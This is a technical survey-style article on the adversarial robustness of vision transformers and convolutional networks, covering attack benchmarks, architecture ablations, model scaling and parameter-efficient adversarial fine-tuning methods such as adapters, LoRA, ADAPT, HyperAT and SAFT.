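In 2021, several groups asked whether vision transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks even without adversarial training. Shao and colleagues concluded that they do, after attacking publicly available networks, each tuned by its own designers, with PGD and AutoAttack at radii from 0.001 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.26/255 to 2.6/255. The last two columns of the table come from a separate experiment on frequencies at a radius of 0.01.

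| Network | Clean | AutoAttack, 0.26/255 | AutoAttack, 0.77/255 | Low frequencies only, 2.6/255 | High frequencies only, 2.6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6% | 48.1% | 6.0% | 59.8% | 40.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 39.8% | 5.4% | 55.8% | 33.4% |
| ViT-B/16 with convolutional front end | 84.0% | 27.7% | 0.9% | 79.0% | 7.3% |
| T2T-ViT-14 (merges neighbouring tokens) | 80.1% | 12.9% | 0.1% | 75.8% | 3.1% |
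| MLP-Mixer-B/16 (patches, no attention) | 73.8% | 34.5% | 3.8% | 60.0% | 6.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S (modern convolutional) | 82.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% | 76.4% | 6.8% |
| ResNet50-32x4d (older convolutional) | 77.6% | 13.2% | 0.2% | 59.0% | 3.3% |

The plain transformers have a clear lead at 0.26/255, but this gave them no protection against attacks of practical size. A radius of 0.26/255 is about a quarter of one brightness level, so saving the attacked picture as an ordinary image file would erase the perturbation. At 1.3/255, just above one level, AutoAttack reduced every network's accuracy to 1% or less, except for one transformer at 8.4%. At 4/255, the usual radius for ImageNet, Rebuffi and colleagues measured 0% accuracy for their ordinary ViT-B/16.

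Attention does not explain it well either. MLP-Mixer has no attention and came close to ViT-B/16. Swin-S, a transformer that uses 4×4-pixel patches and restricts attention to small windows, scored only 7.9% at the smallest radius. Training mattered at least as much as architecture. The transformer that kept 8.4% was also a ViT-B/16, but it was trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which favors parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly. At 0.26/255 it reached 59.8%, 20 points above the standard version.

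Shao and colleagues also tested robustness with randomized smoothing, which does not depend on any particular attack. The method classifies many copies of a picture with random noise added and takes the most common answer. With high probability, that answer is guaranteed not to change if the picture is altered within a certain L2 distance. A separate denoising network cleans the copies before they are classified. At a distance of 0.5, the answer was both correct and guaranteed for 39.7% of pictures with ViT-S/16, 34.8% with ConvNeXt-S and 26.8% with a ResNet-50. This suggests that the transformer is more robust, but the guarantee applies to the denoiser and the classifier together, and the denoiser was harder to train for the ResNet. With denoising, ViT-S/16 classified 64.8% of noisy pictures correctly and the ResNet-50 47.8%, so the denoiser may account for part of the lead.

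### High frequencies

The table also shows the conflict between the two accuracies on a small scale. One version of ViT-B/16 has a convolutional front end, which processes the image with part of a ResNet before the transformer blocks. Its clean accuracy is 8.3 points higher than that of the plain ViT-B/16, but its robust accuracy at the smallest radius is 12.1 points lower. T2T-ViT-14, which repeatedly merges neighbouring tokens into one, is also more accurate on clean images than the plain transformers and far less robust.

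Shao and colleagues explain this in terms of frequency. Any picture or perturbation is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next, as in thin lines, sharp edges and fine texture. Convolutional and token-merging blocks pick up this local detail well. If some of it consists of non-robust features, learning it raises clean accuracy but also gives an attacker more features to exploit.

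To test this, they ran PGD with 40 steps, kept only some of the perturbation's frequencies, and added those to the image. The low-frequency version kept a 32 by 32 block of the 224 by 224 frequency components, and the high-frequency version kept a 192 by 192 block at the high end. High frequencies alone cut the accuracy of the hybrid network, which has a convolutional front end, from 84.0% to 7.3%, while low frequencies alone left it at 79.0%. The plain ViT-B/16 kept 33.4% accuracy under the high frequencies, but it lost more than the hybrid under the low ones, falling to 55.8%.

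PGD evidently finds different weaknesses in the two designs. The filter acted only after PGD had finished its search, so the experiment does not measure how well either design withstands an attacker confined to low frequencies from the start. Such an attacker could search for better low-frequency perturbations than the ones left after filtering.

The gain in clean accuracy is harder to attribute to the extra blocks. Paul and Chen list a ViT-B/16, pretrained on the same amount of data, that is almost exactly as accurate as the hybrid. The plain network's 75.7% may therefore partly reflect the particular checkpoint or how the images were preprocessed. T2T-ViT-14 had no pretraining and is less than half the size of ViT-S/16.

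### Matched training removes most of the lead

Shao and colleagues chose separately tuned networks because a common recipe could favour one design. In 2021, Yutong Bai and colleagues instead trained both kinds of network under the same settings. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, retested two of these networks at 4/255. DeiT-S, a small vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, had 66.4% clean and 35.6% robust accuracy, while a ResNet-50 had 68.2% clean and 36.7% robust accuracy. The test used 1,000 pictures, so the difference of about one point in robust accuracy is well within sampling error.

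The ResNet needed only a different activation function for this. An activation function is the nonlinear step that a network applies to each number between its layers. ResNets usually use ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and has a sharp corner at zero, whereas transformers usually use GELU, which is smooth.

Some groups had reported the opposite, that transformers are more vulnerable to adversarial patches, but this claim did not hold up either. In a patch attack, the attacker may repaint one small square of the image completely. One study reported a robust accuracy of 6.25% for DeiT-S and 24% for a ResNet-50, but a stronger attack by Croce and Hein reduced the ordinary DeiT-S to 0% and the ordinary ResNet-50 to 1.2%. Their attack briefly tries every position for the square and then concentrates on the most promising fifth.

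The transformers kept one advantage after adversarial training, in that their robustness carried over better to attacks they had not trained on. Against L2 perturbations with a radius of 2, the robust DeiT-S kept 40.1% accuracy and the ResNet-50 15.6%. Against L1 perturbations, where the limit applies to the sum of all the changes, the figures were 21.7% and 3.1%.

### Which parts of the architecture matter

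Croce and Hein then rebuilt a ResNet-50 step by step into ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that copies many design choices from transformers but has no attention. They started each version from an ordinarily trained network and gave it the same short adversarial training of 16 passes through ImageNet with a one-step attack at 4/255.

| Network | Clean | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
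| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| with GELU | 61.8% | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| with patch stem | 61.4% | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| with patch stem and GELU | 64.4% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| with patch stem, GELU and depthwise convolutions | 64.6% | 35.0% | 38.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 65.2% | 37.9% | 29.5% |

A patch stem is a first layer that cuts the picture into separate squares, as a ViT does, instead of sliding overlapping filters across it. Depthwise convolutions filter each channel of the internal representation separately. When Croce and Hein added them, they also widened the network to keep its size roughly constant. The patch stem alone did not improve L-infinity robustness and GELU alone added 1.5 points, but together they added 5.3 points, along with 3.7 points of clean accuracy.

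The patch stem also more than doubled L2 robustness. Croce and Hein suspect this is because it works on small, separate groups of pixels, which reduces the number of dimensions in which the two kinds of perturbation can differ. Another change, Layer Scale, which adds learned multipliers to each block's output, raised ConvNeXt-T's L-infinity robustness from 36.5% to 37.9% but lowered its L2 robustness from 36.7% to 29.5%.

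The gains held in longer training of 100 passes through the data. A ResNet-50 with GELU reached 68.9% clean and 36.7% robust accuracy, the version with all three changes reached 69.9% and 44.0%, and ConvNeXt-T reached 70.7% and 46.2%. The two improved networks needed attacks of two or three steps during training, because one-step attacks caused catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks. Croce and Hein also used two steps for the ResNet-50, to match ConvNeXt-T.

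Both accuracies rose together in these results, whereas in ordinary training the blocks that raised clean accuracy lowered robustness. Singh, Croce and Hein later replaced the patch stem of several networks with a convolutional one and found that robustness carried over better to L1 and L2 attacks. Their ViT-B with a convolutional stem has 76.8% clean and 56.0% robust accuracy on the images used by Reznik and colleagues, against 74.7% and 49.7% for the plain ViT-B/16. The two had different training recipes, so the stem may not account for the whole difference, but the high-frequency weakness that Shao and colleagues found is clearly not a fixed property of convolutional blocks. Adversarial training can teach a network to ignore fragile detail that it would otherwise use.

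### The best current models and the effect of size

A copy of RobustBench's ImageNet list on PyPI from May 2026 has 30 entries. A Swin-L transformer ranks first, with 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Another Swin-L follows with 78.92% and 59.56%, and a convolutional ConvNeXt-L reaches 78.02% and 58.48%. All three have just under 200 million parameters, so at this size the choice between a transformer and a convolutional network makes a difference of about one point. The entry with the highest clean accuracy, 81.48% with 58.50% robust accuracy, combines two networks. The list is incomplete. Among other omissions, it has no entry from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) or for the ViT-B/16 of Rebuffi and colleagues.

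The figures that Reznik and colleagues give for robust models all come from the same 1,000 pictures, so they can be used to compare model sizes. In the table, the ConvNeXt and ViT models have convolutional stems and come from Singh and colleagues, and the two Swin models come from the group that leads the list. The last column gives the difference between the two accuracies, which is the boundary error that Zhang and colleagues defined.

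| Model | Parameters | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 million | 73.4% | 50.1% | 23.3 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 million | 75.0% | 53.6% | 21.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 77.1% | 58.5% | 18.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.1% | 60.5% | 17.6 |
| ViT-S | 23 million | 73.4% | 49.5% | 23.9 |
| ViT-B | 87 million | 76.8% | 56.0% | 20.8 |
| Swin-B | 88 million | 77.6% | 57.7% | 19.9 |
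| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.0% | 61.4% | 17.6 |

Larger networks have higher natural and robust accuracy, and robust accuracy rises faster, so the gap between the two shrinks. The gains also get smaller as networks grow. Tripling the size from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B added 8.4 points of robust accuracy, but more than doubling it again added only 2.0.

We can measure how much clean accuracy a robust network loses by comparing it with an ordinarily trained network of the same design, because a smaller boundary error does not imply a smaller loss. For the ResNet-50s on the PyPI list, clean accuracy falls by 12.5 points, from 76.52% with ordinary training to 64.02% for the best robust version. For the ViT-B/16 of Rebuffi and colleagues, it falls by 5.76 points. This suggests that newer and larger networks lose less, although the training recipes also differ.

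More data has helped greatly on CIFAR-10. The 2019 TRADES network reaches 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The top model on RobustBench, a large convolutional network trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, reaches 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is only about a point below the 94.78% of RobustBench's ordinary reference network, though that network is much smaller. These results support the view that a shortage of data causes much of the conflict. Repeating them on ImageNet would take a lot of compute, and Wang names the compute needed to generate attacks throughout training as the main obstacle to larger runs.

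Higher natural and robust accuracy has not made robust networks classify more like people. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The four networks used to make the pictures matched people's choices about half the time on average, which follows from the design because only one network in a pair can agree with a person. Seventeen other robust models provided a fairer test. They agreed with people on 67.3% of the same pictures, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among those 17, the larger and more robust models were no closer to human judgment than the rest.

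## Fine-tuning with adapters and what it does to robustness

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained vision transformer, which means they train it further on a smaller set of images for their own task, such as telling bird species apart. Full fine-tuning updates all 86 million parameters of a ViT-B/16, so each new task needs its own copy of the whole network. Linear probing freezes the network and trains only a new classification head. Adapters and similar modules lie between these extremes. Developers invented them to save storage and memory, but the choice of module can also change how robust the fine-tuned network is.

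### Four ways to change a network with few parameters

A bottleneck adapter is a tiny two-layer network that developers insert into each transformer block. Steitz and Roth (2024), in *Adapters Strike Back*, write it as

$$\mathrm{Adapter}(x) = \mathrm{GELU}(xW_{\text{down}} + b_{\text{down}})\,W_{\text{up}} + b_{\text{up}}, \qquad x \mapsto x + \mathrm{Adapter}(x).$$

The first matrix projects a token's 768 numbers down to a much shorter list, whose length is called the adapter's width. GELU then acts on each number, the second matrix projects the list back up to 768 numbers, and the block adds the result to the original token. Fine-tuning changes only the adapters and the classification head.

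An adapter of width 8 has 768 × 8 = 6,144 weights and 8 biases in its down-projection, and 8 × 768 = 6,144 weights and 768 biases in its up-projection. That makes 13,064 parameters, about 0.2% of the 7 million in the block around it. Twelve such adapters, one per block, have 156,768 parameters. The small width also restricts the adapter, since everything it adds to a token depends on just eight numbers.

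Developers usually initialise an adapter to output zero or close to it, so that training begins from the behaviour of the pretrained network. The adapter's position in the block has little effect on clean accuracy. When Steitz and Roth tried adapters of width 8 in four positions on 19 small tasks, average accuracy ranged only from 75.1% to 76.0%, with the best result at the end of the block.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, changes existing weight matrices instead of adding layers. It freezes a matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

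$$h = W_0x + \alpha BAx.$$

If $W_0$ is 768 by 768 and the rank is 8, then $A$ is 8 by 768 and $B$ is 768 by 8. Together they have 12,288 parameters, compared with 589,824 in $W_0$. After training, a developer can add $\alpha BA$ to $W_0$ and discard $A$ and $B$, so the finished network needs no extra computation. An adapter can't be merged into $W_0$ this way because it has a GELU between its two matrices.

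Bias-only tuning, also called BitFit, trains only the network's existing biases and adds no new parameters. Biases are the constants that a layer adds after multiplying its input by its weights, and they make up about 0.1% of a ViT-B's parameters.

Prompt tuning leaves the weights unchanged and adds learned tokens, called prompts, alongside the class token and the patches. Like the class token, a prompt starts out the same for every picture, and the other tokens can use it through self-attention. In the simplest version, the prompts enter only at the first block, and ten of them add 7,680 parameters. A stronger version, prefix tuning, gives every block its own prompts.

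### Robust accuracy during ordinary fine-tuning

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) studied how such methods affect robustness when training includes no defence against attacks. They started from a ViT-Base pretrained on 14 million images and fine-tuned 231 models with seven methods. These were full fine-tuning, linear probing, BitFit, LoRA, bottleneck adapters, Compacter, which is an adapter that builds its matrices from much smaller ones, and (IA)³, which learns only multipliers for some of the network's internal values.

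They attacked the models every 50 training steps at first and less often later, using PGD with 15 steps of 0.25/255 at a radius of 1/255. The small radius makes sense because an ordinary ViT-B/16 has no robust accuracy left at 4/255, the usual radius for ImageNet.

On Caltech-256, a collection of about 30,000 photographs in 256 classes, clean accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 steps and settled there. Robust accuracy rose to only about 25% at around step 400, then fell steadily to about 10%. The initial rise is partly trivial, because the new parts of the network start with random values, so it can only guess at first, and robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The fall is more informative, because the network also became less robust on the pictures it classified correctly. Clean accuracy was at most about 90% at step 400, so at least about 28% of those pictures were still classified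 correctly under attack, compared with about 11% at the end.

Li and colleagues suggest that the network first learns to use the features it already has from pretraining, and later picks up fragile features of the new dataset that add a little accuracy. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features, but the experiment did not show which features the network used at either stage. A weakness of PGD is unlikely to explain the fall in robustness. The usual loss gives PGD smaller gradients to follow as a network's predictions become more confident, which would make the later models look more robust.

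Robust accuracy also rose and then fell on the other datasets, to different degrees. On CIFAR-10, it stayed fairly stable while clean accuracy gained its last two points. On Caltech-256, CUB-200 (200 bird species) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds), robust accuracy dropped sharply over roughly the last ten points of clean accuracy. Stopping early would therefore preserve some robustness without adversarial training, but only against very small perturbations and with noticeably lower clean accuracy.

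Robustness to a change of style followed a different pattern. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on one part of DomainNet, such as clip art, and tested them on the other parts, such as sketches and photographs. Accuracy on the other parts rose with ordinary accuracy, then levelled off and declined only slightly at the end. Full fine-tuning reached the highest average, 73%, and linear probing the lowest, 61%. Choosing a method by this test alone would therefore favour full fine-tuning, which does poorly under adversarial attack.

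### Which method keeps the most robustness

To compare the seven methods, Li and colleagues plotted the clean and robust accuracy of every checkpoint, kept those on the Pareto frontier, and measured the area under it. A larger area means better trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy. The second column gives the approximate share of parameters that each method trains.

| Method | Trained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
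|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.13% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.07% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ | 0.07% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | 1.19% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Bottleneck adapter | 2.03% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.01% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

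The adapters here had a width of 96, not 8, which is why they account for 2% of the parameters.

BitFit has the largest area on the two CIFAR datasets, 81.5% above the average of all methods on CIFAR-10 and 75% above it on CIFAR-100. Compacter has the largest area on the other three, by 24% on Caltech-256, 34.6% on CUB-200 and 57.5% on Stanford Dogs. (The paper's text swaps the two CIFAR percentages, and also those for Caltech-256 and Stanford Dogs.)

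According to Li and colleagues, the best method changes because the tasks differ in difficulty. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 all occur in the pretraining data, so the network already has suitable features and only needs to adjust its biases to use them. Telling 200 bird species apart depends on finer details, many of them fragile, and the network has to change its intermediate layers to pick them up. Compacter can make such changes, but its compact matrices limit how much new detail it can learn. In this account, full fine-tuning learns too many fragile features, while linear probing cannot adapt enough.

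The table supports only part of this. BitFit is within 0.01 of Compacter on each of the three harder datasets, the smallest difference the rounding can show. BitFit is therefore a good choice on every dataset, whereas Compacter does worse than full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Where the change is made cannot be what matters most either. LoRA and bottleneck adapters also act in or around the attention layers, which Li and colleagues consider the better place, yet BitFit beats both on all five datasets.

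The number of trained parameters fits the results somewhat better. On Caltech-256 and CUB-200, the three leading methods are the ones that train between 0.07% and 0.13% of the parameters. Compacter and the ordinary adapter sit in the same place in each block, but Compacter has far fewer parameters and a larger area on four of the five datasets. However, (IA)³ trains as few parameters as Compacter and does badly on CIFAR-10, so parameter count does not explain everything either. The listed learning rates also differ by a factor of 50, from 0.00001 for BitFit to 0.0005 for LoRA on CIFAR-10, and slower learning leaves more checkpoints from the early phase, when robustness is highest.

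The area also includes checkpoints that few developers would use, so a high early peak can give a method a large area even if it loses most of its robustness by the end of training. Li and colleagues note that BitFit peaks higher than the other methods but declines faster. Someone who trains until clean accuracy stops improving would learn more from comparing the final models than from comparing areas.

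All these results come from datasets of 60,000 pictures or fewer. Li and colleagues also tried Places365, which has about 1.8 million pictures of scenes, but clean accuracy reached only about 50% and robust accuracy about 5%, too low to show a trend.

### A model that counts the same features twice

Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why updating more parameters should hurt robustness. They adapt the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones (mean $\pm\eta$, variance 1). In the pretrained classifier, the strong feature has a weight of zero and each weak feature has a weight of $1/d$. Fine-tuning adds another $1/d$ to the weight of each of $k$ weak features.

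They treat the classifier's output as a sum of $k + d$ independent terms. For 99% accuracy, the mean of this sum must be 2.33 standard deviations above zero, which requires

$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}.$$

With a larger $k$, weaker features are enough for high accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning, where $k = d$, makes the network more vulnerable to adversarial attacks because it can reach that accuracy with many very weak features.

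The mistake is in the word "independent". The $k$ updated weights act on features that are already in the sum, so the same noisy number enters twice. Reading one thermometer twice does not give a more accurate average. Counted correctly, $k$ features have a weight of $2/d$ and the other $d-k$ have a weight of $1/d$. The mean is $\eta(d+k)/d$, as before, but the variance is

$$\frac{4k + (d-k)}{d^2} = \frac{d+3k}{d^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \eta \ge \frac{2.33\sqrt{d+3k}}{d+k}.$$

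For 10,000 weak features, the two formulas give the following minimum values of $\eta$:

| Updated weights | Formula of Li and colleagues | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0233 | 0.0233 |
| 3,333 | 0.0202 | 0.0247 |
| 10,000 | 0.0165 | 0.0233 |

When fine-tuning updates every weight, all the weights double. The output keeps the same sign for every input, so no prediction changes, and the required feature strength is $2.33/\sqrt{d}$ with or without fine-tuning. If fine-tuning updates only some weights, the features must be slightly stronger than before, because unequal weights average out noise less well than equal ones.

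Even with the variance corrected, the model gives no reason to expect one fine-tuning method to be more robust than another. Fine-tuning cannot change the strength $\eta$, which is a property of the data. The classifier also ignores the strong feature for every value of $k$, so Tsipras and colleagues' attack, which shifts each number by $2\eta$, always defeats it. The measured rise and fall of robust accuracy and the areas in the table do not depend on the model, so they remain valid.

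### Training the modules on attacked pictures

To make a network robust at the usual perturbation radii, developers have to train the adapters adversarially. The attack runs against the complete network, but training updates only the adapters. A training run normally fixes the balance between natural and robust accuracy, so getting a different balance requires changing the loss and training again.

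Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024), in *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, did this with prompts. Their loss for a picture $x$ with label $y$ and prompts $\theta_p$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADAPT}} = \mathcal{L}(f(\theta_p, x), y) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}},$$

where the first term measures the error on the clean picture and the second the effect of an attack. In one version the second term is the error on the attacked picture. In the other it is the difference between the outputs for the clean and the attacked picture, as in TRADES. The attack has to compute its gradients with the current prompts in place, because prompts trained on attacks that leave them out give almost no protection against an attacker who includes them.

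ADAPT trains the classification head, the patch embedding (the linear map that turns patches into tokens) and prompts in every block. Together these have 820,000 parameters, about 1% of a ViT-B. On CIFAR-10, the first version reached 79.05% clean accuracy and 38.27% under a ten-step PGD attack, and the second reached 68.43% and 40.21%. Adversarial training of the whole network reached a robust accuracy of 53.41% in Eskandar and colleagues' own test, though they describe about 40% as competitive with full fine-tuning. AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 19.90% for the first version and 34.77% for the fully trained network, so ADAPT kept little more than half the robustness of full training.

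*Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduces HyperAT, which generates LoRA matrices with a hypernetwork instead of training them directly. A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the parameters of another network. This one takes learned vectors that represent a training method, a block and a position in that block, and outputs the pair of LoRA matrices for that method and position. The four training methods are standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART (which gives extra weight to misclassified pictures) and DKL (a newer loss that also compares clean and attacked outputs). At each step, HyperAT picks one of the four at random, attacks the batch using that method and updates the hypernetwork. After training, it averages the four sets of LoRA matrices into one.

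On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, HyperAT reached 85.54% clean accuracy and 50.29% under AutoAttack, compared with 87.22% and 48.55% for standard adversarial training of the whole network. It thus gained 1.7 points of robust accuracy but lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy, another compromise between the two. An ordinary LoRA module trained with DKL alone was about as robust, at 50.40%, but had only 83.45% clean accuracy. HyperAT's advantage over this module, the most robust single one, is therefore about two points of clean accuracy, and it trains about twice as many parameters, 18.3 million against 9.4 million.

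Before averaging, a single HyperAT run produces four modules that balance clean and robust accuracy differently. The module for standard adversarial training has 87.11% clean accuracy and 49.15% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while the one for DKL has 83.0% and 50.21%. A user could in principle choose among them, but the range is narrow, and gaining about one point of robust accuracy means losing about four points of clean accuracy. Lv and colleagues use these differences only to improve the average.

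Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, train a small subset of the model's existing weights instead of adding modules. Their method, SAFT, runs one pass of adversarial training through the data and records the size of each parameter's gradient. It then trains only the 5% of weights with the largest gradients in the attention and MLP layers. In a ViT-B on CIFAR-10, the top 5% of parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient.

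These parameters also matter after training. When Wang and colleagues set them to zero in a fully trained robust ViT-B, robust accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 43.60% to 3.70%, whereas setting a random 5% to zero only lowered it to 39.48%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 85.04% to 29.82%, so the selected weights support clean accuracy as well as robustness. When the weights were selected using gradients from clean rather than attacked images, the same adversarial training reached only 54.33% clean and 25.36% robust accuracy, compared with 82.55% and 44.41% for SAFT.

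The next table shows results for ViT-B models on CIFAR-10. The PGD attack uses 10 steps in the first two rows and 20 in the others.

| Study | Method | Trained parameters | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eskandar and colleagues | Whole network | 86 million | 82.42% | 53.41% | 34.77% |
| | ADAPT, first version | 0.8 million | 79.05% | 38.27% | 19.90% |
| Lv and colleagues | Whole network | 85.2 million | 87.22% | 50.25% | 48.55% |
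| | LoRA | 9.4 million | 87.87% | 48.63% | 47.25% |
| | HyperAT | 18.3 million | 85.54% | 53.93% | 50.29% |
| Wang and colleagues | Whole network | 85.2 million | 85.04% | 43.60% | 41.16% |
| | LoRA | 4.7 million | 79.51% | 41.58% | 38.63% |
| | SAFT | 3.1 million | 82.55% | 44.41% | 41.61% |

SAFT beats LoRA by 3.04 points in clean accuracy and 2.83 points in accuracy under PGD-20. Compared with training the whole network, SAFT is 2.5 points less accurate on clean images but about as robust. Its half-point lead under AutoAttack is within the sampling error of about one point for 10,000 test images.

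SAFT's three-point gain over LoRA is hard to interpret because results for LoRA itself vary by more than that. Lv and colleagues also trained LoRA on a ViT-B for CIFAR-10, with the same radius and number of epochs. Their version scored 8.4 points higher on clean images and 7.1 points higher under PGD-20 than the LoRA in the SAFT comparison, and it beat SAFT on both measures. The two groups used different learning rates and LoRA settings, and their pretrained networks may differ too, since their results for training the whole network are also far apart. In Wang and colleagues' own test, DoRA, a refinement of LoRA that adjusts the direction and size of the weights separately, closed about half of the gap between LoRA and SAFT, with 43.18% under PGD-20.

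The training loss can move the balance much further than the choice of module does. Wang and colleagues trained SAFT with three losses:

| Loss used with SAFT | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.55% | 44.41% | 41.61% |
| TRADES | 87.00% | 43.07% | 41.04% |
| MART | 70.68% | 45.12% | 40.50% |

TRADES raises clean accuracy by 4.5 points but lowers robustness under AutoAttack by about half a point. MART scores highest of the three losses under PGD-20 but lowest under AutoAttack, and it lowers clean accuracy by 12 points. A developer who tested only with PGD could easily choose the wrong loss.

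Training fewer parameters does not make adversarial training faster, because every PGD step still requires a forward and backward pass through the whole network. On one graphics card, a training step took 1.12 seconds when training the whole network, 1.11 with SAFT and 1.63 with LoRA, which has extra matrices to multiply. Peak memory fell from 6.55 GiB to 5.58 GiB with SAFT and to 6.13 GiB with LoRA. The larger saving is in storage when a developer needs many versions of one network, because the developer stores only the changed parameters for each version.

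### When the backbone must already be robust

The networks in the table began with ordinary pretraining. Lv and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both measured 0% robust accuracy at 8/255 after ordinary training, yet LoRA and SAFT came within a few points of the robustness of a fully trained network. A robust backbone is therefore not always necessary if the modules can change the features inside the network.

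Input prompts give the frozen layers extra tokens to process, but they don't change the weights those layers apply to a perturbed patch. With only input prompts and a new head trained, ADAPT reached 44.72% clean accuracy and 15.24% accuracy under PGD. Also training the patch embedding, the first layer a perturbation passes through, raised these figures to 67.8% and 29.44%.

Eskandar and colleagues then tested whether input prompts do badly only because they have fewer parameters. They kept the number of prompts at 96 and spread them over more and more blocks. With all 96 at the first block, clean accuracy was 27.33% and robust accuracy 18.34%. With 24 at each of the first four blocks, these rose to 40.03% and 24.83%, and spreading the prompts further changed little. Since the number of parameters stayed the same, access to deeper layers must have made the difference. They attribute the poor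 performance of input prompts to the fragile features of the frozen backbone. This is plausible, but a direct test would repeat the experiment on a robust backbone, where input prompts should lose much less accuracy if the explanation is right.

Modules that work well on CIFAR-10 can also fail on harder tasks. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, LoRA reached 55.53% clean accuracy but only 4.89% under AutoAttack. SAFT reached 54.40% and 14.34%, and training the whole network gave 58.82% and 14.92%. LoRA was therefore much less robust than SAFT despite similar clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that low-rank corrections become inadequate when a task is far from the pretraining data. That explanation fits TinyImageNet poorly, because its images come from ImageNet, the dataset they used for pretraining. The larger number of classes or an unsuitable learning rate could be responsible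 instead.

A robust backbone is most useful for the lightest methods, such as linear probing and input prompts, because they rely on the backbone's existing features. The starting values of the new parameters may also matter. Li and colleagues cite *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Andong Hua and colleagues, 2024), which proposes an initialization designed for robustness. But adversarial pretraining on a large dataset is expensive, and a robust backbone's lower clean accuracy carries over to the fine-tuned model. An ordinary backbone with removable modules keeps its original features, so the same network can still serve users who care only about clean accuracy.

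## Blending a clean and an adversarial class token

The fine-tuning methods above add modules to a trained network. Rebuffi and colleagues instead trained a whole ViT-B/16 from scratch on clean and attacked images together, and gave it two interchangeable class tokens. With the clean token, the network is very accurate on ordinary images but has no robustness to attacks. Switching to the adversarial token makes it robust but lowers its clean accuracy somewhat. A user can mix the two tokens to get a balance between these extremes without further training.

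### AdvProp and its separate normalization layers

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, wanted to use attacked images to raise clean accuracy. But training only on attacked images lowered the clean ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional network, from 81.7% to 78.2%. Earlier attempts to train on a mixture of clean and attacked images had usually hurt clean accuracy too.

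Xie and colleagues blamed batch normalization. A BatchNorm layer subtracts from each internal value its mean over the current batch of images, divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. If a value averages 0 on clean images and 2 on attacked ones, an evenly mixed batch has a mean of about 1, which is wrong for both. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) had already proposed the "two-domain hypothesis" that clean and attacked images come from different distributions and need separate statistics.

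AdvProp therefore gives the network two sets of BatchNorm layers, main and auxiliary. Each training step generates adversarial examples using the auxiliary set, computes the clean loss with the main set and the adversarial loss with the auxiliary set, and updates the shared parameters on the sum of the two losses. After training, the developer discards the auxiliary layers. AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's clean accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2% and its accuracy on ImageNet-A by 7 points. Networks smaller than B4 gained at most 0.4 points on ImageNet.

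AdvProp is not a defence, because the developer discards the layers that handle attacked images. It also takes a lot of compute, as *Fast AdvProp* (2022) points out. With a five-step attack, each batch needs seven forward and backward passes instead of one: five for the attack and two for the losses.

### Separate parameters matter, separate statistics do not

Two sets of BatchNorm layers duplicate both the batch statistics and the learned scales and offsets. Rebuffi and colleagues tested which of these matters by training ResNet-50s on clean ImageNet pictures and pictures attacked at 4/255. When the two kinds of picture shared everything, robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end of training. It stayed above 34% with fully separate BatchNorm layers, and was just as high when the pictures shared the statistics but had their own scales and offsets.

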